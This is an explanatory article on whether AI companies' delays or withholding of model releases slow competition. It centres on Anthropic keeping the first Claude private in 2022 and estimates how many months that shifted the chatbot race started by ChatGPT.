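# Delaying or withholding AI releases to avoid speeding up competition

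## How could releasing an AI model speed up a race?

Releasing a new AI model could give other companies a reason, or the means, to build and ship their own sooner and with less care. OpenAI called this danger "acceleration risk" in 2023. Partly because of this concern, Anthropic did not offer the public a working version of its chatbot Claude that it had in 2022, and OpenAI put off launching GPT-4 until 2023 while it spent months on testing and commissioned forecasts.

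Whether delaying or withholding a release works depends on how much later developments happen than they would have otherwise. Nobody can observe that directly, but one can trace the routes by which a release reaches competitors and ask which of them a given act of restraint blocks.

### From pretraining to release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. Only a few companies build them. The main American ones are OpenAI (which makes GPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and SpaceX's AI division (Grok). Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba follow closely. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the American nonprofit SCSP, lists scores of 163 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks.

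Work on a model starts with pretraining, the largest stage, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. Further training turns it into a usable assistant. The developer then tests the model, usually lets its own staff use it, and may give outside testers access. Release comes last, when the developer makes the model available to the public or to paying customers.

A company can have a usable model long before the public does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking skills, reports that the company opened an early version to staff on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. Six weeks later, Anthropic gave access to a small group of partners. The public got a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, only on June 9, according to mythos.one, an unofficial site.

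### How a release reaches rivals

Most simply, a release can show competitors that an approach works. Training a large model is expensive and may fail, so a company that has watched a competitor succeed takes less risk by trying the same thing. GPT-2, a text generator OpenAI announced in February 2019, shows how little information rivals need. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), came with a technical paper and benchmark scores but without the full model, its training code or its dataset. It explained that GPT-2 was a direct scale-up of an earlier model, with more than ten times the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and more than ten times the data. OpenAI expected that some researchers could reproduce the result, and about six months later it knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, according to *How to Share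 Dangerous AI*. Some of them might have done so without the announcement, since other researchers had already published similar ideas about the value of scale.

A release can also reveal demand. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, Google had already built a conversational model, LaMDA, but had not opened it to the public. Google learned from ChatGPT's release how many people wanted a chatbot. Its staff soon asked executives at a company meeting whether ChatGPT represented a "missed opportunity", according to the CNBC account in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. Google later declared a "code red", and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that ChatGPT could threaten the future of its search business, as Goldman (2025) recalled.

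Investors also react to releases. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT came out, though the launch was probably not the only reason, since Microsoft had backed OpenAI since 2019. A release can also lead investors to sell. Some technology and energy stocks fell in January 2025 after DeepSeek released R1, a model roughly as good as OpenAI's o1 and much cheaper, as Axios reported in *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that computing power mattered more than ever.

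Altman's response to R1 is also the clearest example of a release that changed a rival's launch dates. "We will pull up some releases," he wrote in a post quoted in The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. The cause is less clear in cases without such an admission. The Independent's *OpenAI rushes out new AI model after ‘code red’ declared* (2025) reports that OpenAI brought forward GPT-5.2 in December 2025 after Google's Gemini 3 beat ChatGPT on several tests. But Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that the model was a direct result of the company's "code red" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) covers the release of cheaper versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's flagship models within hours of each other in September 2026, but the timing alone is not enough to tell which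 of them, if either, had moved its date.

Finally, competitors can use a released model too. They can probe it to see what it does well, or they can collect its outputs and train a weaker model on them, which is called distillation. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller versions. Distilling someone else's model saves much of the time and cost of developing a capability independently. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

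The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) have since made similar accusations. In a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese developers, they write that Moonshot extracted significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that companies which distill on this scale develop models in much less time. It is uncertain how much time distillation saves. The counts of exchanges are Anthropic's own, and SCSP cautions that benchmark scores cannot show how much of a model's progress came from distillation and how much from Chinese developers' own engineering.

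### What a developer can hold back

A developer worried about these effects has several options. It can decide not to train a model, or to train it later. It can withhold a model, which here means choosing not to release a usable model and setting no release date. It can delay a model by moving its planned release to a later date. It can launch the model quietly, with deliberately little publicity, in the hope of drawing less attention from rivals and investors. It can also keep its methods unpublished, whatever it does with the model. These options differ a good deal in what they keep from competitors.

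| Form of restraint | What it closes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Not training | All five channels, for that model | Rivals can still build the same thing themselves |
| Training later | All five, until the later date | All five afterwards |
| Withholding | Evidence of demand; study of the product and training on its outputs | Proof that it works, and some pressure on investment and launch dates, if word gets out |
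| Delaying release | The same as withholding, until release | All five afterwards |
| Quiet launch | Nothing fully; it weakens the effects on demand, investment and launch dates | Proof and training on outputs, for any rival who looks |
| Not publishing methods | Nothing fully; it makes copying slower | All five, though rivals must work out the method |

Even without releasing a model, a developer can speed up a race by publicizing what the model can do. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 but publicized its results. Anthropic similarly kept Mythos Preview from the public but published a system card of more than 200 pages, with scores on dozens of tests. The card told competitors that a general-purpose model had found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. A developer that wants to avoid showing rivals what is possible has to withhold such demonstrations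 as well as the model. Anthropic acknowledged this in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), saying that it generally does not publish research on making models more capable, because it does not want to speed up progress, and that it tries to be careful about demonstrations too.

A developer can also release a model to only some customers. Anthropic provided Mythos Preview to organizations that maintain important software, limited its use to cybersecurity, and charged $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Restricting access this way makes distillation much harder because the developer knows every customer, but competitors can still learn that the model exists and that someone will pay for it.

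Withholding a model has another limit: the developer's own researchers can still use it to build the next one, so a company can slow its rivals a little while speeding itself up. Carried far enough, this becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same. When Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them compared with having no AI, the average answer was around four times. Anthropic estimated that the effect on its overall rate of progress was less than twofold, because progress also depends on having enough computing power to test promising ideas in large experiments. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one its staff reported.

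These figures rest on staff impressions and the company's own modelling. When Anthropic followed up on claims that the model had made major research contributions by itself, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than people had first thought, or of a different kind. The gain, though well short of double, still went to Anthropic alone for the six weeks before any partner had access. Of the six options, only the two that concern training slow the developer's own research as well as everyone else's.

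### Other reasons for holding back

Most decisions to hold back a model have had little to do with racing. The most common public reason is fear of misuse. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because it thought people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. The company released larger versions step by step, starting with one that was 8% of the full size, as MIT Technology Review described, and published the complete model in November 2019. It said it wanted to give researchers time to study the technology and discuss the consequences. In its announcement, OpenAI mentioned slower AI progress only as a consequence of any attempt to control such research.

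Anthropic reasoned similarly about Mythos Preview. The skills that help a defender find a flaw in software also help an attacker exploit it, so the company wanted defenders to have the model first. It said the restriction was not required by its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. The programmer Simon Willison, who often writes about new models, thought the restriction sounded necessary and relayed Anthropic's argument that the software industry needed time to prepare (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). In both cases, the purpose of waiting was to let other people get ready, which could succeed without any rival slowing down.

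Google was cautious about LaMDA for a different reason. In December 2022, Pichai and Jeff Dean, who led the company's AI work, told staff that a company of Google's size had to move conservatively because of the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. A chatbot that gave convincing but wrong answers could damage trust in Google's other products. Three years later, co-founder Sergey Brin said Google had been "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots "say dumb things", and that it had also invested too little, according to Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*. To outsiders in 2022, LaMDA looked much like the first Claude, since both were capable chatbots that their makers had chosen not to release.

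Companies also withhold technical details for commercial reasons. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware and training methods, citing both competition and safety. The Mythos Preview system card is less explicit about the reasons. In it, Anthropic credits the model's unexpectedly large gains mainly to advances by its human researchers, but declines to describe those advances because they are "research-sensitive". That could mean that publishing them would speed up the whole field, or that it would give competitors a valuable method. Publication would do both, so a company that keeps such information secret protects its commercial position while also avoiding speeding up the field.

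A company's stated reasons for holding back a model are hard to check, because the same decision can protect the public, the company's brand and its lead over competitors, and the company has an incentive to mention only the most admirable motive. It may also gain from announcing the decision. Critics accused OpenAI of withholding GPT-2 to generate hype, a charge that a former OpenAI intern discussed in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). The digital-rights group EFF left open whether withholding the model was right, but objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing them up.

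Outsiders can test a company's stated reason for withholding a model against its conduct. A company that fears misuse has good reason to warn people, as OpenAI loudly did in 2019 and Anthropic did in April 2026. A company that fears a race has reason to say nothing, since announcing the model would itself push competitors to move faster. But silence also fits a company that is guarding a trade secret or whose product is not good enough yet. Judging a quiet case therefore relies heavily on what the company wrote down and when. Anthropic's account of the first Claude in *Core views on AI safety* dates from March 2023, about a year after it trained the model and more than three months after ChatGPT had shown what such a product could do.

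## What did Anthropic hold back in 2022, and why?

In that two-sentence account of the first Claude, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the model in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research rather than deploy it to the public. It added that it had since begun deploying Claude because the model's lead over the best publicly available models had shrunk. Most other information comes from interviews, nearly all given after ChatGPT's success, and from research Anthropic published while it was withholding the model.

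### From training to launch

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in early 2021, intending to release commercial products eventually. The company said in a May 2021 funding announcement that it would build more capable systems and "then deploy these systems in a way that benefits people" (quoted in Matuschak's research notes, *Anthropic AI*).

Accounts differ on when the first Claude was ready. Anthropic gives the date as spring 2022. In *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for TIME magazine, Perrigo writes that training ended in the summer, when the company had about 50 employees. He also writes that ChatGPT came out about three months after chief executive Dario Amodei decided against a release, which would place the decision around late August. The spring and summer dates could both be right, because a chatbot is trained in several stages and "trained" could refer to any of them.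 According to an automated summary of Y Combinator's *Anthropic Co-founder* (2025), an interview with Tom Brown, a version of Claude worked inside the chat program Slack by the middle of 2022. Anthropic therefore probably had a chatbot that people could use by the summer.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30. By early 2023 Anthropic was letting selected outsiders try Claude through Slack, on condition that they not discuss it publicly at first. TechCrunch's reporter could not get access, so *Anthropic's Claude improves on ChatGPT but still suffers from limitations* drew on testers' posts from the weekend after a media embargo ended. Scale AI, a data company with early access, published its comparison of Claude and ChatGPT only after Anthropic relaxed its social media rules. Anthropic launched Claude publicly in March 2023.

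Anthropic therefore kept Claude from the public for between six months and a year. Only the delay before ChatGPT's release, which lasted three to eight months depending on which date is correct, could have helped prevent a chatbot race from starting.

### The reasons Anthropic gave afterwards

In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic gave safety research as its reason for not deploying Claude and did not directly say that it feared a race. But the two sentences about Claude follow Anthropic's explanation of why it doesn't publish its capabilities research and takes care with demonstrations, so withholding Claude seems to be an example of the same policy. Elsewhere in the essay, Anthropic warned that rapid progress might set off "competitive races" in which companies or countries deploy untrustworthy systems.

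According to the essay, Anthropic trained the model despite this worry because it believed that some safety problems appear only in large models and that some safety methods work only on them. It wanted to study models near the frontier without its research speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, and training a strong model but keeping it in the laboratory was one way to do so.

By 2024, the race had become an explicit reason given for holding Claude back. Perrigo writes that Amodei worried about the consequences of releasing it, chose to continue internal safety testing, and wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. That is Perrigo's wording. In the remarks Perrigo quotes, Amodei is more hesitant, saying "I suspect it was the right thing to do," and then, "But it's not totally clear-cut."

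Amodei was much firmer in February 2026. He told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that Anthropic had feared a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave the company too little time to make such systems safe, NDTV reported. He described a "one-time overhang" in which Anthropic and a couple of other companies could see how powerful the models were but the public could not. Once another company released a chatbot, he considered the arms race under way and Anthropic free to launch. He thought the delay had "probably" gained the world a few months.

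These statements fit together fairly well. A company that wants to do safety work first has a reason to avoid a race that would leave less time for it. But the emphasis shifted from research in 2023 to the arms race in 2026. Amodei may have become more willing to talk about competitors. He may also have been remembering the decision in light of what ChatGPT set off, and by then the story made his company look good.

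Other accounts from inside Anthropic emphasize different reasons. *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*, a New York Times article from July 2023, attributes the decision to employees' fear of how people might misuse Claude, similar to the reason OpenAI gave for GPT-2. The summary of Brown's interview with Y Combinator lists uncertainty about Claude's effect on society and underdeveloped infrastructure for serving the model to users. Amodei's accounts leave out the infrastructure problem, which matters because a company that is not ready to run a chatbot for large numbers of people gives up less by waiting. The summary is too brief to show how much weight Brown gave this problem.

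### What the founders said before the decision

The best evidence from before ChatGPT is the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, released on March 4, 2022, around the time Anthropic was training Claude or shortly before. The host asked how the company fitted into a race towards ever more powerful systems. Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic needed large models for its safety research but should not be "racing ahead" or building models far bigger than everyone else's. He said it also should not "ramp up excitement or hype about giant models" and should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art."

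His sister Daniela, the company's president, gave an example even closer to what happened next. She was explaining why Anthropic had become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with legal protection if it puts its mission ahead of shareholders' returns. If Anthropic built a language model it thought was unsafe, and a shareholder wanted to make money from it as a product, she said, the company could answer that it wanted to do more safety research before releasing it.

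The interview makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented its concern about racing after ChatGPT came out first. It doesn't show that this concern was the deciding factor in the summer, because nobody in the interview mentions Claude or a planned release. Both siblings also treated products as something for later. Daniela Amodei said that the company was doing research and development at the time, and that deployment might come "down the road." So Anthropic seems to have kept to its research plan when it found it had a model good enough to sell, rather than cancelled a launch. That still counts as withholding, but it was an easier choice than pulling a finished product with a launch date and customers waiting.

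Anthropic's researchers briefly discussed the timing of releases again that April, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). They wrote that aligning AI systems felt like a clearly good thing to do, but that "how and when to deploy these systems poses more challenging questions." Their concern was that machines writing at large scale might change human culture in unpredictable ways. They did not discuss how a release would affect competitors.

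### When is the gap small enough?

The second of the two sentences in *Core views* implies a rule of holding a model back while it is well ahead of what the public can use and deploying it once the gap has narrowed. Anthropic did not explain the reasoning, but it is easy to infer. A chatbot far better than anything on the market shows rivals that such a thing is possible and gives them a reason to hurry. Rivals learn little from one that roughly matches existing products. Amodei's 2026 account amounts to the same rule, since ChatGPT's release narrowed the gap.

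Anthropic did not say how to measure the gap or how small it has to be. It wrote that the gap was "smaller," which suggests Claude was still somewhat ahead in March 2023. A reader noticed this when Anthropic shared the essay on a forum popular with AI safety researchers. An employee had recently told him that the company wanted to stay near the front of the field but not lead it, to avoid speeding up the race. The reader wondered whether Claude was ahead of public models but level with other companies' unreleased models.

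If a company already had an equally good chatbot in its own laboratory, releasing Claude would not show it anything new about whether the technology works. The release could still reveal demand, as ChatGPT's launch did to Google.

The rule also makes the timing of Anthropic's releases depend on its least cautious competitor, because once another company goes first, the rule gives Anthropic no reason to keep waiting. And because the rule permits releases slightly ahead of the frontier, several companies following it could still push the frontier forward in small steps as they respond to one another.

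### What Anthropic published in the meantime

Anthropic kept Claude private but published a good deal about how to build a similar model. In the April paper, Bai and colleagues describe in detail how they turned a language model into a chat assistant by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which means training a model on people's judgments of its answers. Paid workers typed messages to the assistant and saw two replies each time. They picked the more helpful one or, when their task was to provoke bad behavior, the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which reply people would prefer. They then trained the assistant to write replies that the preference model scored highly.

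The largest assistant had 52 billion parameters. The researchers collected roughly 160,000 comparisons, and in the last phase they gave the workers an improved assistant about once a week for five weeks. Workers preferred its replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, although Bai and colleagues cautioned that this might not hold for real-world tasks. The paper includes a picture of the chat window and sample conversations, including one where a researcher asks for help with a software bug. The paper never uses the name Claude, and the assistant may have been an earlier or weaker model. But anyone who read the paper in April 2022 knew that Anthropic had a working chatbot and roughly how it had made it.

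The most useful result for a competitor was probably that RLHF improved large models on nearly all tests that gave no worked examples, though it made small models worse at standard language tests. A company with a large model could therefore make it more pleasant to use without making it less capable. Bai and colleagues also thought that only collecting human feedback, training a preference model and running RLHF were essential, and noted that their procedure was somewhat simpler than OpenAI's and Google's. They released the helpfulness data and promised to release the harmlessness data later, arguing that safety would suffer if companies treated such data as a commercial advantage.

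Anthropic's most important rivals already knew much of this. OpenAI had used RLHF to make InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, and Google had trained LaMDA for conversation with a different method. Both companies had used models somewhat larger than Anthropic's. OpenAI probably also saw the results before the paper came out. In the acknowledgements, Bai and colleagues thank Jan Leike, Jacob Hilton and Jeff Wu, who had all worked on InstructGPT, for comments on a draft. The paper added training for harmlessness, the weekly updates and detailed measurements of how the method works at different model sizes. It offered more to companies that had not yet built an assistant than to OpenAI.

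Anthropic's policy of not publishing capabilities research did not stop any of this, because the company classed RLHF separately, as "alignment capabilities" work. In *Core views*, Anthropic acknowledged that such work is often economically valuable and that people in AI safety disagree about whether RLHF was safety research. Anthropic believed it was, since later safety methods built on it. That is a fair defence of publishing it, but a policy meant to avoid speeding up AI progress still exempted one of the techniques that chatbot makers needed most. RLHF is the step that turns a raw language model into a product people want to talk to, and Anthropic's own measurements showed that it made large models more capable.

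In December 2022 Anthropic published another such technique in *Constitutional AI*. It took assistants already trained on human feedback to be purely helpful, then trained them to be harmless as well by having an AI model, instead of people, judge the harmfulness of their answers against a short list of written principles. Other developers could use the method to make a chatbot safer with much less human labor. The paper came out about two weeks after ChatGPT, so it cannot have prompted OpenAI's launch, though it may have helped companies that followed.

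Because Anthropic withheld Claude, competitors could not test it, train on its answers or see how the public reacted to it. They may still have heard about it privately. In the forum discussion of Anthropic's essay, one commenter believed that word of Claude's abilities had leaked to OpenAI employees, and guessed that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because someone there saw or heard about an impressive demonstration. The commenter offered no evidence and thought the guess only about 30% likely. Another participant replied that launching ChatGPT was OpenAI's own decision even if it felt pressure from Anthropic, and that building a model rivals hear about speeds up a race less than releasing it to the public.

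## Did withholding Claude delay the chatbot race?

Withholding Claude probably delayed the chatbot race by up to three months compared with releasing it in August 2022. But OpenAI heard rumors of Claude anyway, and they seem to have made it launch ChatGPT sooner than planned. If OpenAI had never heard about Claude, the race might have started in March 2023 instead of on November 30, 2022.

### How OpenAI came to launch ChatGPT

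OpenAI worked on a chatbot for most of a year before launching one. According to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), which draws on interviews with the staff behind the chatbot, ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a tool from December 2021 that searched the internet and wrote answers. The team liked WebGPT's conversational interface and connected a similar one to GPT-3.5, a successor to the text model GPT-3.

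Early testers liked the chatbot less than OpenAI had hoped. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, recalled in Kahn's *The inside story of ChatGPT* (2023) that they were unsure what they were supposed to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but it lacked the right data. In the fall of 2022 it shelved the general chatbot, according to a Forbes article that Willison (2025) quotes. It reversed that decision in November, after the specialized versions failed to catch on inside the company and image generators such as Stable Diffusion set off a boom in AI tools.

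OpenAI also had a much better model on the way. Kevin Roose described its plans in a February 2023 New York Times article, reprinted in Khaleej Times as *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*. Three people with knowledge of the company told him that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023, along with a few chatbots for trying it out. In mid-November 2022, an executive told staff to release a chatbot within two weeks, using the older model. ChatGPT came out thirteen days later. Roose reports that some executives feared rival companies, which he does not name, would upstage OpenAI by releasing their own chatbots before GPT-4. They also thought that an early release would bring in feedback they could use to improve GPT-4.

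Rumors about an Anthropic chatbot led OpenAI to rush out its own, according to a June 2026 Reuters investigation republished by Inside Retail. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that some OpenAI employees were building a "super-assistant" while John Schulman, a co-founder, worked separately on a chat interface. At one point officials considered launching the assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022 they heard that Anthropic might be working on a chatbot, and chief executive Sam Altman told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. One of the four remembered the new instruction as "we got to ship this in two weeks." The journalist Karen Hao also attributes the rushed launch to these rumors in her book *Empire of AI* (2025).

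### Was the rumor the reason?

Roose and Reuters both report a plan to launch with GPT-4, a sudden change in mid-November, and fear of a competitor. Roose's account is especially useful because he published it before GPT-4 came out, so his sources could not have adjusted their memory of the plan to fit the actual release date. But all of these sources are anonymous, and some of the same people may have spoken to Roose, Hao and Reuters, so the three accounts may not be fully independent.

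OpenAI staff who spoke on the record gave other reasons. Two researchers told The Verge that Schulman had the deciding vote and that he and Altman wanted an early release because they thought it was important to get AI to people quickly. Some colleagues had seen other companies' chatbots fail and wanted to wait for GPT-4, or at least for something more polished. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, recalled that weeks before the launch, executives spent a whole meeting debating whether to release the tool at all. Altman favored "just trying it," according to OODA Loop's summary of a CNBC interview with Lightcap.

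These explanations can all be true. Altman may have wanted to try a chatbot anyway, and then the rumor gave him a reason to do it immediately. Staff speaking with the company's permission may well have preferred not to say that a smaller competitor had frightened them.

The rush itself is some evidence for the rumor. Staff canceled their Thanksgiving plans and spent the two weeks looking for safety problems, because nobody had yet tested the system for security vulnerabilities. Fear that someone else was about to launch first explains both why OpenAI would launch before GPT-4 and why it couldn't wait until after the holidays, while a wish for user feedback explains only the former.

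The rumor doesn't explain why OpenAI had a chatbot to launch, since Christina Kim, one of the researchers, told The Verge that much of the system already existed when the two-week sprint began. The forum commenter who guessed in 2023 that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT largely because someone saw or heard about Claude was therefore half right. Reuters's sources confirm that word got out and that OpenAI acted on it, but they describe rumors rather than a demonstration, and the rumors changed only the launch date.

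Bai and colleagues' April paper had already shown that Anthropic could build a chatbot, so what OpenAI learned in November was more likely that Anthropic might soon offer one to the public. Anthropic had decided against that, at least for the time being, but OpenAI had no way to know, because a company withholding a finished chatbot looks to competitors much like one about to launch.

### Counting the months

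The effect of withholding Claude depends on when the race would have started otherwise. Suppose that the race starts when the first company releases a capable chatbot to the public, and that only Anthropic and OpenAI are close to doing so. The start date is then the earlier of their two launch dates:

*start of the race = min(Claude's launch, OpenAI's launch)*

This gives three different dates, depending on what Anthropic does and what OpenAI knows.

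| Scenario | Claude's launch | OpenAI's launch | Start of the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic releases Claude when it is ready | Late August 2022 | Later | Late August 2022 |
| Anthropic withholds Claude and OpenAI hears about it (what happened) | March 2023 | November 30, 2022 | November 30, 2022 |
| Anthropic withholds Claude and OpenAI hears nothing | March 2023 or later | Mid-March 2023, with GPT-4 | Mid-March 2023 |

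Compared with releasing it in late August 2022, withholding Claude delayed the start of the race by three months, to November 30. Keeping Claude entirely secret could have delayed the start by about six and a half months, to March 14, 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. The leaked rumor therefore brought the start forward by about three and a half months.

The gain and the loss are consistent because they come from different comparisons. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had to decide whether to release a model it had already trained, so that decision should be judged against an August release. Amodei makes this comparison when he says that the delay probably gained the world a few months. A critic who asks whether the world would have been better off if Anthropic had never built a chatbot has to compare what happened with the March date instead. In that comparison, Anthropic sped up the race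 even though it released nothing.

The Anthropic supporter who answered the forum commenter ranked the options similarly, from the one that speeds up AI development least to the one that speeds it up most: not building a model, building one in complete secrecy, building one that competitors hear about, showing it off in public, and releasing it to customers. On this ranking, Anthropic deserves credit for avoiding the worst option, and the calculation supports that. But two options rank better than what Anthropic did, and another commenter objected that an action can be very bad even when worse ones were available.

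Starting later would also have had a drawback. If OpenAI had waited until March, the public's first capable chatbot would have been GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one behind ChatGPT. People would have had less time to get used to the technology before encountering a powerful version of it. If society adapts better to small steps, the early launch was partly a benefit.

### How solid are the three months?

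The gain was three months only if Anthropic could have served the public in August. That is uncertain, since Tom Brown later listed underdeveloped infrastructure among the reasons for waiting. If Anthropic could not have run Claude for large numbers of people until the end of October, withholding it gained only one month. In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' CEO Speaker Series, Dario Amodei put the delay at roughly six months. Claude launched publicly in March 2023, so a six-month delay means it could have been released in mid-September, for a gain of about two and a half months.

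The calculation also assumes that Claude would have started a race as ChatGPT did. There were reasons to doubt this in 2022. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped, and OpenAI had demonstrated a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier that year to almost no reaction. Even ChatGPT looked unpromising before its release. About 50 friends and relatives tried the prototype, and roughly 10% of them used it every day. Claude came from a little-known company and, perhaps with a waiting list or a price, might have drawn little attention outside the industry.

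But Claude could have started a race without becoming popular. If a rumor was enough to make OpenAI launch in two weeks, a public release would probably have had a similar effect. OpenAI had begun building its chatbot early in 2022, so ChatGPT might have come out in September or October. In that case, withholding Claude still delayed ChatGPT by between one and two and a half months.

### How solid is the March date?

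The loss from the rumor is harder to establish. It depends on a plan that Reuters's sources say OpenAI "considered" at one point, and Roose dates the planned launch only to early 2023. If OpenAI had launched its chatbots in mid-January, the rumor would have brought the start of the race forward by about six weeks. GPT-4 could also have taken longer, because OpenAI was already holding it back for months of testing and might have felt less pressure to finish without ChatGPT's success.

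OpenAI might also have launched the older model early even if it had never heard the rumor. Executives had debated a release, Altman was in favor, and the company's losses gave it a strong reason to try out a nearly finished product. Financial documents that Kahn saw projected less than $30 million in revenue for 2022 and a net loss of about $545 million. If Altman would have ordered the launch in December or January anyway, the rumor moved it up by a few weeks rather than a few months.

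Other companies limited how long the race could be delayed. Sundar Pichai said in 2025 that Google knew "in a different world" it would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line," Goldman reports. He said the product still had many problems in late 2022 and the public would not have accepted it from Google. If Pichai is right, Google would have started the race sometime in 2023 even if Anthropic and OpenAI had both held back. But he was guessing in hindsight, and his account makes Google look less like it missed its chance. Google had also held back until then out of caution. Still, its work on LaMDA makes it unlikely that the race could have been delayed for many years.

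The estimate of the delay gained by withholding Claude is better supported than the estimate of the delay lost to the leak. The gain depends mainly on when a working model was ready, and Anthropic's statements, its research and outside reporting all point to the middle of 2022. The loss depends on what a few executives would have done in a situation that never arose. A reasonable estimate is that withholding Claude delayed the race by one to three months compared with releasing it, and that the leak prevented a further delay of between a few weeks and three and a half months.

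### What ChatGPT set off

OpenAI launched ChatGPT quietly, calling it a "low-key research preview" and announcing it with a blog post and a short message from Altman. Many employees who were not directly involved, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch, according to a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2023) quotes. In an internal poll that The Verge describes, most staff predicted between 10,000 and 50,000 users.

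More than a million people signed up for ChatGPT within five days. Roose reports that when Brockman posted later in December that sign-ups had reached two million, Altman asked him to delete the post and told him that advertising such rapid growth was unwise. Altman worried that too much hype could provoke regulators or raise expectations for later releases. By early February ChatGPT had more than 30 million users, according to two people with knowledge of the figures. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, considered that number much more reliable than the widely repeated 100 million, which came from a company that estimates web traffic.

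ChatGPT had close to a quiet launch, but it still alarmed rivals. A developer can limit its own publicity but cannot stop users from telling each other about a free product they like. Once millions of people were using ChatGPT, deleting a post about the user numbers could hide very little.

Google reacted within days. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) reports that the company's whole agenda changed in nine days, after Pichai decided to prepare a series of AI products immediately. Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, had to persuade the executives who reviewed new technology to give up their usual caution.

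Google launched its chatbot, Bard, in March 2023, the same month OpenAI released GPT-4. ChatGPT had probably pushed other companies to deploy their own models, according to the AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*. The institute's managing director, Sarah Myers West, called the competition "a race to the bottom" and worried that companies were releasing products whose behavior no one fully understood.

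Bard's March release fits Pichai's later remark, since it came a few months after ChatGPT's launch. Google might therefore have released a chatbot at about that time anyway. But ChatGPT led Google to hurry a range of products through a review process that had previously slowed them down. Measuring a release's effect only by when rivals launch their products would miss this loss of caution.

Investors moved quickly too, with Microsoft investing as much as $10 billion in OpenAI in January. OpenAI was already raising money when it launched the chatbot, though it told Kahn the timing was a coincidence. Financial documents showed that OpenAI expected its revenue to rise to $200 million in 2023 and more than $1 billion in 2024. The Chinese search company Baidu was preparing a chatbot for March, and Anthropic itself was reportedly in talks to raise $300 million.

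Hao argues that this money would not have arrived without ChatGPT. She reports that Google's leaders had rejected Jeff Dean's proposal to pool the company's computing power and train one giant model, and accepted it only after ChatGPT alarmed them. Chinese companies and investors began to fund very large models seriously only after ChatGPT had shown that such models could make money.

The start of the race therefore affected some later models much more than others. OpenAI had nearly finished GPT-4 before ChatGPT came out, so moving ChatGPT's launch by three months would have barely changed when OpenAI could build GPT-4. Google started Gemini after the launch, when it merged its two AI laboratories in response to ChatGPT, and released the first version in December 2023. If the chatbot race had started three months later, Gemini could have been delayed by nearly as long.

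## What did OpenAI's delay and forecasts before GPT-4 achieve?

OpenAI spent about seven months preparing GPT-4 for release, which made the model safer. There is no sign that the delay slowed competitors. OpenAI launched ChatGPT four months into that period, and Microsoft offered the public a version of GPT-4 five weeks before the official launch. Forecasters OpenAI recruited predicted that a longer wait and a quieter launch would each reduce the danger of a race. OpenAI seems to have chosen neither, and it never published how large the forecasters expected the effects to be.

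### The risk OpenAI had in mind

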